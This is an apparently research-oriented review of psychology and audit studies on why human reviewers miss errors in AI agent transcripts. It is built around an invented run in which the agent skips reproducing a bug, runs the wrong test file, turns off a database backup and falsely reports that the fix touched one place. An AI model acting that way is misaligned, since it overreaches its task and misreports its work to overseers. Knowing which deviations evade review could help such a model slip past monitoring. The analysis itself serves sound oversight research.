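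Printing the wrong word in capitals, as MOSES, made people somewhat more sensitive to the errors, but they still missed a quarter of them. The clearest improvement came from asking "What sea did Moses part?" just before the question about the Ark. That question reminds people of something true of Moses but not of Noah, whereas capitals draw attention equally to everything the two have in common. For a reviewer, the equivalent might be a question shortly before step 8 about which tests are in the address file.

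Paying people for accuracy helped even less. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. In two experiments with 613 students in total, the unpaid group fell for an average of 8.9 of the 20 faulty questions, the 15-cent group for 8.2 and the 30-cent group for 7.8. The paid students did not give more correct answers overall, but they chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing.

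Other studies found larger effects from careful reading. In a Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997), which Büttner includes, the illusion rate was 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight. According to *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, people told to read slowly were more likely to notice when a text disagreed with their memory than people told to read quickly. The thesis *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* also reports that mental load and instructions affect detection. Some of these gains may come from a greater readiness to object, as they did for Kamas and colleagues, but some probably reflect better detection.

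Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2017 study by Cantor and Marsh in which expertise also reduced the illusion. This seems to conflict with Reder and Kusbit's finding that studying the facts beforehand did not help. Experts may know more about what distinguishes two similar things, while a student who has just read "Noah took two animals" has only refreshed one fact. If so, an experienced programmer should be better than a novice at catching a wrong test file, but mostly in code whose files the programmer knows well.

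Missing an error can also affect what people remember. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which participants later had to supply the key name. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in the earlier question, and 2.7% if they had seen the right one. A reviewer who misses a wrong file name may later be less sure which file was right.

### Contradictions within a text

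In the Moses experiments, the reader already knows the fact that exposes the error, but when two distant passages contradict each other, that fact is in another part of the text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, studied readers who miss a contradiction and still believe they have understood the text.

In two pilot studies, students read a 1,600-word text about visual perception in which a sentence near the end contradicted an implication of earlier passages. In the second pilot, 95% of the students were confident that they understood the late passage in relation to what came before, and in interviews none said they had noticed a contradiction. But the text was hard, and many students admitted they hadn't understood the earlier passages, so they may have had nothing to compare the late passage with.

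The task in the main experiment was easier in almost every way. Ninety-four students read short texts on three topics, including politics and the media. The researchers told them to search for contradictions and showed them examples. The contradictory sentences were adjacent, at the end of the text, and students could reread as much as they liked. In one text, polls showed unexplained swings in party support, and the next sentence explained why opinions were so stable.

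Half the students read only the final paragraph, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the grammar of the contradiction. In the "given" version, the last sentence referred to "this stability" as if the text had already established it. In the "new" version, the sentence ended with the conclusion that confusion was "stabilizing political opinions". The table shows how often students missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

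| Length of text | Contradiction worded as given | Contradiction worded as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Three paragraphs | 23.4% | 51.1% |

In texts without a contradiction, students with the longer text wrongly flagged the last two sentences about as often as the others did (19% versus 15%), so they were not simply more reluctant to object.

Glenberg and colleagues argue that grammar has this effect because readers treat the parts of a sentence differently. When readers reach "this stability", they look back for the stability it refers to and don't find it. A new claim has nothing earlier to match, so they just add it to what the text has said so far. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that the extra paragraphs give readers more places to attach the last sentence, some of which don't reveal the contradiction.

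Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers are confident because they assume by default that they understand, until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar word. Readers get no such signal from a contradiction if they never compare it with the earlier passage. Expertise may not make this confidence more reliable. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, a later study of physics and music students, Glenberg and Epstein found that the more expertise students had in a field, the less well their confidence predicted their ability to verify inferences from texts in that field.

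Readers missed contradictions between neighbouring sentences even in an essay about opinion polls, which has no usual sequence of events, so these misses don't depend on a script. When a reviewer misses a false claim in an agent's report, ordinary reading habits may be enough to explain it. The main experiment did not test whether distance matters, because the two contradictory sentences were always adjacent.

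### Slowing down without objecting

Researchers can also look for signs that readers have registered an inconsistency, rather than asking them about it. In a story from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), discussed by Richter and Singer (2017), Mary is described as a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. People tend to read sentences like this more slowly, which suggests that the earlier description still affects how they read the later sentence.

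But a reader who slows down may not conclude that anything is wrong. Richter and Singer treat the cheeseburger as a reason for readers to update their picture of Mary, who may have given up her diet or may be ordering for a friend. A reader who finds such an explanation has no error to report. Similarly, a reviewer who pauses at the disabled backup may report nothing after deciding that the agent must have needed exclusive access to the database.

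A long pause on a line of a transcript is poor evidence that the reviewer caught an error there. In the Moses experiments, Reder and Kusbit's participants spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), cited by Kamas and colleagues, people also took longer to accept a false statement than to reject it. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* reports some signs in eye movements and brain activity that readers process anomalies they fail to detect, but these effects were weak and need to be replicated.

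### What would pass in the invented transcript

In the invented run, the agent tested billing addresses instead of billing dates at step 8. The reading experiments suggest how reviewers might respond to that mistake and some alternatives, though nobody has tested these cases.

| What step 8 might have run | What it has in common with the right command | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| `test_billing_address.py` | Type of file, most of the name, place in the routine | Usually passes |
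| `test_billing_dates.py`, with an option that skips the newest tests | Everything except what the option implies | Usually passes |
| `test_login.py` | Type of file, place in the routine | Some reviewers object |
| A spelling checker | Place in the routine | Stands out |

The test count is another clue to the substitution. The date file had twelve tests at step 4 and the agent added one at step 6, so the right command would have reported thirteen, but step 8 reported fourteen. A reviewer who wants to know whether the tests passed gets the answer from the word "passed" and has little reason to count.

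Turning off the backup is more like the bicycle crash, because a backup command is not a natural part of fixing a date. If the task had been to move the database to a new server, the same command would have looked like sensible preparation, and more reviewers would probably have accepted it. This counts against the claim that reviewers pass over whatever fits no script, since people in these experiments were worst at noticing errors that nearly fit.

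The false claim in the final report, "The faulty comparison was in one place", takes the comparison as given and presents the number of places as new. Glenberg and colleagues' students missed errors in this form most often. If the agent had written "the only faulty comparison is now correct", a few more reviewers might have looked back to check that there was only one.

These experiments don't show whether readers would notice the skipped reproduction, because they all used texts containing a wrong word or sentence, and an omission gives the reader nothing to compare.

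The predictions also rest on tasks much smaller than a review. Participants read single questions or a few paragraphs, and those in the payment experiments could earn at most €12 in bonuses. The Moses questions used facts that people have known since childhood, whereas a reviewer has seen `refunds.py` once, at step 2, and may have forgotten it. That should make the contradiction in the report harder to catch than Moses on the Ark. But a reviewer can search the transcript for the file name, and may look harder when a mistake would lose customers' invoices.

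## Search and monitoring experiments: rarity, narrow goals and trust as rival explanations

A reviewer may approve the invented run for reasons other than reliance on a script. Faults may be so rare in the reviewer's work that looking hard for them seems pointless. The reviewer may also care only about the date fix, be tired after a long day of reading transcripts, or trust the agent. Psychologists have studied all of these causes, mostly with pictures, which have no usual order of events for a viewer to fill in.

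### Rare faults

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images like those at an airport baggage check. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as prevalence (the share of reviewed items that contain a target) falls is called the prevalence effect.

Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven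 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, but one would expect people to try harder with apparently real patients.

If the same rates held for agent transcripts, 1,000 of them would produce the following numbers of misses.

| Source of the miss rate | Faulty transcripts per 1,000 | Miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
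| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Evans and colleagues | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| Evans and colleagues | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of misses falls as faults become rarer, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. With the mammography figures, about 14% of approved transcripts would be faulty at 50% prevalence, but only 0.4% at 1% prevalence. A team could therefore find that nearly all its approved transcripts are sound and still be missing 30% of faults.

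Part of the explanation is a shift in the decision criterion, which is how suspicious an item must look before a person objects to it. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few errors as possible. If half of the transcripts are faulty, the best criterion is midway between the average sound transcript and the average faulty one. The reviewer then catches 84% of the faulty transcripts and wrongly rejects 16% of the sound ones. With the same criterion at 1% prevalence, 1,000 transcripts would produce about two misses and 157 false alarms. To minimise errors at a prevalence of *p*, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is this many times likelier to come from a faulty transcript than from a sound one:

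(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* = 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99

With this stricter criterion, the reviewer raises less than one false alarm but misses nine of the ten faulty transcripts. That is sensible only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the midway criterion is best again.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the criterion changed with prevalence but d′ did not. The time people took to decide that an image contained no target also changed with prevalence, which Wolfe and Van Wert attribute to a separate threshold for giving up the search. The mammography results fit a pure criterion shift less well. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.8 respectively, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

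Giving up early should matter a lot with long transcripts, especially when the final report makes it easy to stop reading. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty answers they can correct if allowed to. If haste is the problem, letting reviewers reopen a transcript they have just approved should recover many missed deviations. It should help much less if they believe the missing step happened. Haste may not explain what people miss when they watch an agent work in real time, because *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in dynamic search to something other than early quitting.

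Rarity can also make people flag more borderline cases. Levari and colleagues (2018) found this when they asked people to judge the colour of dots, whether faces were threatening and whether experiments were unethical. One reason the results conflict seems to be that some experiments gave people feedback on their answers and others didn't. People who review agents often don't find out what they missed, so it isn't obvious whether they will flag more or fewer borderline cases when problems are rare.

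The frequency of each kind of fault matters, not just the overall frequency. A reviewer might see faulty tests every day but a disabled backup only once in a career. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

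Rarity and scripts are hard to separate in ordinary work, because people expect a step mainly when it nearly always happens. An experimenter could give reviewers a batch in which half of the agents skip reproducing the fault. If rarity causes the misses, reviewers should soon start catching the skips. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets do raise detection, along with false alarms. If scripts cause the misses, reviewers who built theirs over years of other work should keep crediting agents with the step for longer. A memory test would separate the two more sharply, because rarity can explain why a reviewer approves the run, but not why they remember the agent reproducing the fault when it didn't.

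### Looking for one thing

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known radiology experiment, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. One scan contained a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Untrained people doing the same search missed it even more often.

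*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used abnormalities that a radiologist would want to report, rather than an irrelevant object such as a gorilla. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When asked directly afterwards, 66% of the radiologists reported no sign of breast cancer and 30% reported no sign of swollen lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

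In a second study, 30 other radiologists read the same scan and chose from a list of possible abnormalities. Only 3% missed the mass, and 10% missed the swollen nodes. But the list named both, and these radiologists read two scans instead of seven. An instruction to "look for anything unusual" might help much less.

Vague goals seem to be a problem in themselves. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific targets and broad categories of target at the same time. They missed 37.5% of the category targets when these were the rarer kind, but only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. For a transcript reviewer, "the tests for the date fix" is a specific target, while "anything the agent shouldn't have done" is a very broad category.

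The experiment most like reading a transcript used text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For some physicians, it was a normal eye examination result ("The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light") in the middle of a passage about bones, and 21.7% of them noted it. For the others, it was a line about not blinking from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% noted it. Neither specialty nor level of training made a reliable difference.

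This result complicates the claim that reviewers pass over whatever fits no script. Neither sentence belonged in the report, but readers noted the *Doctor Who* sentence, which was foreign to medicine, far more often than the one about the eye examination. Part of the gap may come from the question, because a doctor asked for abnormalities has little reason to mention normal pupils. Still, the physicians were reading text at a fair pace, and most passed over the misplaced but familiar sentence. Turning off a backup at step 7 is also an ordinary command in the wrong place, so it may be closer to the eye examination than to *Doctor Who*, and reviewers could pass over it more easily than its strangeness in a date fix would suggest.

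Even the physicians who noticed the oddity did little about it. Only one mentioned contacting the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

Finding one fault can also make it harder to find the next. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others. A reviewer who catches the wrong test file at step 8 may send the work back without asking about the backup.

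To test for a narrow goal, an experimenter could give two groups the same transcript and ask one whether the date fix works and the other whether the agent changed anything outside the billing program. If only the second group finds the disabled backup, the narrow goal explains why the first group missed it. Both groups should be equally likely to wrongly assume that the agent reproduced the bug, since neither question is about that step.

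### Long sessions and wandering minds

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that may appear at any moment, during the Second World War. His participants watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. The share of double jumps they caught fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half-hour. Unlike Mackworth's participants, who couldn't look again at a jump they had missed, tired transcript reviewers can reread a line if they still care enough to do so.

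Fatigue and rarity may both cause misses partly through mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. As usual, people missed more of the targets when they were rare, and they also missed more when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions.

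Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering is the whole explanation, partly because some of the models fitted almost equally well. Another reason for caution is that people decided faster that no T was present when targets were rare, but more slowly when their minds had wandered. Mind wandering therefore can't explain why people give up early, though it may explain other misses, such as when a person looks straight at the target without recognising it.

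Lapses of attention should cause roughly random misses, while a script should make people miss the same steps repeatedly. Showing the same material twice can separate these patterns. A reviewer who misses 30% of the deviations on each reading should miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) both times if the misses are random, but could miss up to 30% both times if the same deviations cause the trouble. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* used this method with pictures. For one kind of display, people missed a target on both presentations 17.8% of the time, too often for random lapses. For another kind, the figure was 4.8%, which random lapses could explain. Repeated misses wouldn't prove that a script was responsible, since some targets are just hard to see, but purely random misses would be strong evidence against one.

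Comparing early and late transcripts in a session could be a misleading test for fatigue. In a study by Bower and colleagues, students falsely recognised more unstated steps after reading several stories from the same script, so even reviewers who aren't tired might credit agents with more steps missing from the transcript as a session goes on. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could mix bug fixes with unrelated tasks. Fatigue should build up whatever the reviewer reads, but the influence of the bug-fix script should grow mainly when the reviewer reads bug fixes.

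### Trust in the agent

People who rely on an automated system may monitor it too little, which researchers call automation complacency. A complacent reviewer wouldn't open the test output at step 8. People may also follow the system's advice even when they can see evidence against it, which is called automation bias. A reviewer with this bias would see the wrong file name but assume that the agent had a good reason for using it.

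In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct a machine less readily than a colleague. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the work deserved 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and it deserved 2. The teachers also saw a list of which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark without grading anything themselves. They then gave their own mark.

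| Mark of 5 was | Said to come from | Average distance from the fair mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | A colleague | 1.386 points |
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | An AI | 1.586 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | A colleague | 1.942 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | An AI | 1.818 points |

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the distance by 0.302 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no reliable difference.

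The mark teachers were shown was three points off, and their own marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, whoever had supposedly graded the work. Goulas and colleagues describe strong anchoring on the mark supplied. Without a group that saw no mark, it is hard to say how much of the error came from anchoring rather than from teachers' own ideas of fair grading. But a reviewer could easily anchor in the same way on "tests pass" in an agent's report, even without special faith in AI.

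Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect on harsh marks to the teachers' belief that the AI was able. That explanation is weakly supported, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions and gave these ratings after choosing a mark. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

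The teachers could see which answers were correct, so this experiment tests reluctance to overrule a mark and provides little evidence about failure to spot errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found a similar result in a much simpler task, classifying patterns of dark and light cells. People with a biased AI adviser made errors on the type of pattern for which its advice was wrong, and almost none on the other types.

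Noticing that an AI makes errors isn't enough to stop people following it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, as did 81.6% of those who weren't warned. Still, people who followed the biased advice more readily tended to find it more helpful.

Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. If programmers are similarly sceptical of coding agents, too much trust would be a poor explanation of what they miss.

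An experimenter could test for trust by telling half the reviewers that a junior colleague produced the transcript. If that half catches more deviations than the other, trust in the AI is part of the problem. Reviewers who mentally fill in a skipped step from a script should do so in both groups, because a person and an AI agent follow much the same routine to fix a bug.

### What each explanation predicts

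The table applies the explanations to the invented run, for a reviewer whose task is to decide whether the date fix works. The predictions are untested. Added steps such as the backup command do little to distinguish the explanations, since nearly all the explanations give the reviewer some reason to let that command pass. The skipped reproduction is more useful, because only the script account predicts that reviewers will remember it happening.

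| Explanation | Omission: fault never reproduced | Substitution: wrong test file | Addition: backup turned off | Distant contradiction: "one place" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Missed, and often remembered as done | Missed more the closer the wrong file is to the right one | Missed, if people pass over what fits no script | Missed more if such bugs usually are in one place |
| Rarity | Missed more if few runs skip a step, but not remembered as done | Missed more if wrong test runs are rare | Missed very often, because this kind of fault is so rare | Missed if the reviewer stops before comparing passages |
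| Narrow goal | Missed unless someone asks about it | Often caught, because the tests bear on the fix | Missed, because backups have nothing to do with the fix | Missed unless the goal includes other files |
| Fatigue | Missed more late in a session | Missed more late in a session, more or less at random | Missed more late in a session, even if strange | Missed most, because comparing passages takes effort |
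| Trust | Excused if noticed, less so under a human label | Missed, because the reviewer accepts "tests pass" | Noticed but excused | Missed, because the reviewer believes the report |

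## Audit experiments: what auditors misremember and overlook in working papers

Financial auditors' work is much closer to transcript review than searching X-rays or reading about restaurants is. A junior auditor tests part of a company's accounts and records the evidence and conclusions in working papers. A more senior auditor then reads the papers and either signs them off or writes review notes on what the junior should redo. Audit managers spend more than half their time on such reviews, according to Bamber and Ramsay's *Workpaper Reviews*.

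Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, lists what a reviewer has to consider at the same time. The reviewer must check that the papers are legible, free of mechanical errors and consistent with each other, and that the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer must also judge whether the client and the junior auditor knew what they were talking about and told the truth. One serious mistake is to accept a client's innocent explanation for an odd figure when the accounts are wrong. Auditors call this a Type II error, and in signal detection it is called a miss.

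Audit reviewers and people who review agent transcripts both read a long, mostly routine record of another's work and know roughly which steps it should contain. But junior auditors decide what to write down, whereas software logs an agent's tool calls automatically, so working papers are a more selective record. Audit review is also meant to develop the preparer in the long term, according to *Coaching Today's Auditors*, while someone who checks an agent's bug fix usually just wants to know whether the work is good.

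### Memory for other people's papers

Auditors usually work from a standard program, so they follow much the same procedures for each client. To check the money that customers owe, for example, they typically start by writing to customers to confirm the balances and end by estimating how much the client will never collect. Rogers (1993), in *An Analysis of Confidence Levels and Retrieval of Procedures*, treats such a program as a schema and, citing Alba and Hasher, suggests that auditors may fill gaps in their memory with normal steps that nobody completed. Rogers didn't test this suggestion, but did test whether auditors are more confident when they think of the procedures in their usual order than when they group them by purpose, and found that they weren't. Confidence and recall both rose with experience, so experienced auditors seem to know the script better.

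Rogers also describes cases from lawsuits that look a lot like substitutions. Auditors had asked a client's customers to confirm their debts and received confirmations, but the customers later denied owing the money. The auditors apparently hadn't noticed that they had written to people at the wrong level of the customers' organisations. They had carried out the expected step on the wrong target, much as the agent did at step 8 of the invented run.

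Lindberg and Maletta (2003), in *An Examination of Memory Conjunction Errors in Multiple Client Audit Environments*, come closer to testing false memories. They had practising auditors work on several clients and found that the auditors sometimes attributed one client's evidence to another. How often this happened depended partly on how well the evidence fitted each of the two clients. Lindberg and Maletta suspect that standard forms and checklists contribute to these errors. Bower and colleagues' students may have mixed up their stories in the same way.

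High stakes seem to reduce some memory errors but not others. Sprinkle and Tubbs (1998), in *The effects of audit risk and information importance on auditor memory*, asked auditors to review the working papers for two accounts and tested them 24 hours later on which items they had seen. The auditors remembered more accurately when the account was risky or the item was important. They were also more likely to go back to the papers when their memory was less accurate, especially for important items. This suggests that reviewers have some sense of when they need to look again. However, Lindberg and Maletta found that higher risk could make mix-ups between clients worse. Reviewers may therefore remember a critical transcript well if it is the only one they handle, but not if they handle many.

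Reviewers also remember less than the people who do the work. Kopp and Bierstaker (2006), in *Auditors' memory of internal control information*, compared senior auditors who filled in a questionnaire about a company's controls with others who reviewed a completed one. Those who filled it in remembered significantly more about both strengths and weaknesses, and their risk assessments were comparable to those of managers at the same firm. In experiments by Carrasco (2016), junior auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks before reviewing papers found more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Programmers who hand every bug fix to an agent lose this kind of practice, though these studies didn't measure the effect of stopping it.

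### Contradictions between papers

The reading experiments by Glenberg and colleagues left open whether distance makes a contradiction harder to catch. In *Two factors affecting an auditor's ability to integrate audit evidence*, Moeckel (1991) had auditors at four levels of experience act as a supervisor reviewing working papers that contained eight contradictory pairs of evidence. The two items in a pair were either in the same audit test or in different ones, which is roughly a difference in distance, and they either repeated the same wording or did not.

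An invented example shows the four combinations. Suppose one line in the inventory papers reads "the Leeds warehouse count took place on 31 December". A contradiction could take any of these forms:

| Where the contradiction is | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory papers | "The Leeds warehouse count took place on 4 January" | "Staff tallied the Leeds stock after the New Year holiday" |
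| In the payroll papers | "Overtime for the Leeds warehouse count on 4 January" | "Nobody worked at the Leeds site between Christmas and New Year" |

Moeckel counted a success when the auditor wrote a review note saying that someone needed to reconsider the evidence. Experienced auditors succeeded significantly more often than inexperienced ones. But both groups missed more contradictions when the two halves were in different tests, and more when the halves were worded differently. Moeckel had expected experience to protect auditors from both effects.

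The false claim in the invented run has both disadvantages, since the final report is far from step 2 and never mentions `refunds.py`. An experienced reviewer should have a better chance than a novice of catching it, but would probably still do worse than if the report had named the files.

Moeckel's result doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because two audit tests differ in subject as well as in position. The success measure also doesn't distinguish auditors who noticed a contradiction but thought it harmless from those who never noticed it. It doesn't rule out that experienced auditors were more willing to object, either.

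Writing review notes may have affected the results. Ballou gave reviewers who specialised in financial services a paper about an unexpected change in an account, and told some of them to write review notes. Those reviewers were more likely to accept an innocent explanation for a misstatement. Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention needed to think of other explanations. A short guide to evaluating such evidence reduced the errors, but when reviewers had both the guide and the instruction to write notes, the two effects offset each other. Asking someone to document every concern about a transcript could therefore make the review look more thorough but be less accurate.

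### Experience and odd evidence

Choo and Trotman (1991), in *The Relationship between Knowledge Structure and Judgments for Experienced and Inexperienced Auditors*, found that experienced auditors remembered more of the atypical evidence than inexperienced auditors did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise strengthens the script and scripts blind people to whatever doesn't fit. The auditors read a description of a company that, according to a partner, might not survive. It mixed items typical of a failing company with atypical items and filler. After another task, the auditors recalled what they could, judged how likely certain unstated items were to be true, and estimated the chance that the company would fail within a year.

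Experienced auditors recalled more atypical items than inexperienced auditors did, while both groups recalled the same number of typical items. Only the experienced auditors recalled more atypical than typical items. This fits the tag model from the memory experiments, in which readers need a schema before they can mark an item as atypical. A novice with a weak idea of what a failing company looks like has less reason to find a healthy order book strange in one.

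But experienced auditors were also more likely to infer that atypical items the description had *not* mentioned were true. After seeing a few oddities, they seem to have expected more. These inferences aren't false memories, because Choo and Trotman asked auditors how likely the items were, not what they had read. Even so, better recall of atypical items doesn't prove better discrimination.

The atypical items in this experiment were also not errors. They were probably signs of health, because the more the auditors inferred that unstated atypical items were true, the lower they put the chance of failure. Remembering such items helps someone who has to question a partner's suspicion, but it isn't the same as spotting that a junior did something wrong. Recall didn't directly predict the auditors' estimates of failure either. The gap between noticing something and using it was more extreme among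 the physicians who noticed a line from *Doctor Who* in a radiology report and did nothing about it.

Being a reviewer may make people more likely to notice what doesn't fit. Ballou describes a 1993 study by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers recalled more of the information that conflicted with a preparer's conclusion than of the information that supported it. In other research Ballou cites, preparers mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their conclusions. A programmer who wrote the request and wants the bug gone may therefore read an agent's transcript less critically than an independent reviewer with the same knowledge.

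### Junior and senior reviewers catch different errors

Audit researchers divide errors in working papers into mechanical ones, such as a wrong total or a missing signature, and conceptual ones, such as relying on a test that can't support the conclusion. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, had seniors and staff auditors (the most junior rank) review a set of working papers. The seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately than the staff auditors did, but mechanical errors less accurately. Ramsay (1994) had found a similar difference between managers and seniors, and Harding and Trotman conclude that reviewers increasingly look for conceptual errors as they rise from staff to senior to manager.

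So more experienced auditors can be worse at detecting one kind of fault. Managers may follow a script for the audit in which they assume the sums are right, because sums usually are. But they may instead not look at the sums because the job at their rank is to judge the reasoning. The cause would then be a narrow goal, as in the search experiments.

Reassigning the goal doesn't seem to be enough, though. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997), 35 managers and 39 seniors carried out either a full review or a specialised one, limited to the kind of error usually assigned to their rank. Specialising did not make the reviews more efficient.

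Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, formed "nominal teams" by pooling the errors found by a senior and a manager who had worked separately. Seniors added mechanical errors to the pool and managers added conceptual ones, with little duplication.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose a senior catches 60% of the errors and a manager 40%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, and the pair catches 76%. If the manager catches only errors that the senior also caught, the pair catches 60%. A script that everyone knows should push the result towards 60%, because both reviewers would pass over the same lines. Owhoso and colleagues' nominal teams did better than complete overlap would allow, and in Harding and Trotman's study a staff auditor paired with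 a senior outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. Much of what these reviewers missed must therefore have depended on who was reading, though some errors could still have escaped both.

When seniors and managers worked together as real teams, they found fewer mechanical errors than the pooled individuals, but as many conceptual ones. Perhaps a manager who knows that a senior has already reviewed the papers doesn't check the details. People reviewing agent transcripts might also skip the details once an automated check has passed.

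Owhoso and colleagues also found that auditors who specialised in one industry lost these benefits in another, where they were not effective at detecting errors. A few months of experience with a billing program may therefore help someone review its transcripts more than years of experience with agents in general.

### What expertise does to the blind spot

The audit studies suggest that expertise reduces the blind spot for odd evidence and contradictions. Someone who knows what a date fix normally involves should find it easier to remember that the backup was turned off at step 7, and should be more likely to connect the final report with step 2. It is less clear whether expertise would help with the wrong test file at step 8. The mismatched file name is the kind of small detail that junior auditors catch better, but its consequence, that the new test never ran, is conceptual. A senior programmer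 might find it when asking what evidence shows that the fix works, but miss it when thinking about the fix's design.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none separately reports how often reviewers noticed a missing routine step, so they can't settle whether experts mentally fill in more missing steps than novices. Audits of accounting estimates show why omissions are hard to find. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* explains that auditors often check a company's estimate by reviewing the process that produced it. If that process left out a critical input, taking a larger sample from it won't reveal the omission, and auditing standards call for a different test. Similarly, a reviewer who spot-checks more of an agent's tool calls still sees only the steps the agent took.

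Auditors who know more may also fail to use that knowledge. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) note that auditors organise what they know about errors mainly by audit objective, while audit tasks usually follow transaction cycles, such as sales or purchasing. They investigated whether this mismatch stops auditors from drawing on errors they have seen before. Agent transcripts are chronological, which may be a poor match for a programmer who thinks of faults by type.

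Experienced reviewers may also misjudge their own reliability. *Audit Judgment Confidence* (Pincus, 1991), a study of 114 auditors, found that confidence was related to experience but not significantly to accuracy. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers, with no difference between staff and seniors. A team that accepts a senior engineer's approval because the engineer sounds sure is relying on weak evidence.

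### How the preparer shapes the review

A reviewer sees the evidence as the preparer has arranged it. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, tested three kinds of memo that a preparer can write to justify a judgment. Auditors judged how well a company's controls would prevent fraud, using materials from a real client that had experienced it. Some wrote a supporting memo, which makes the case for the conclusion. Others wrote a balanced memo, which sets out both sides, or a component memo, which gives the important positive and negative evidence for each part of the task.

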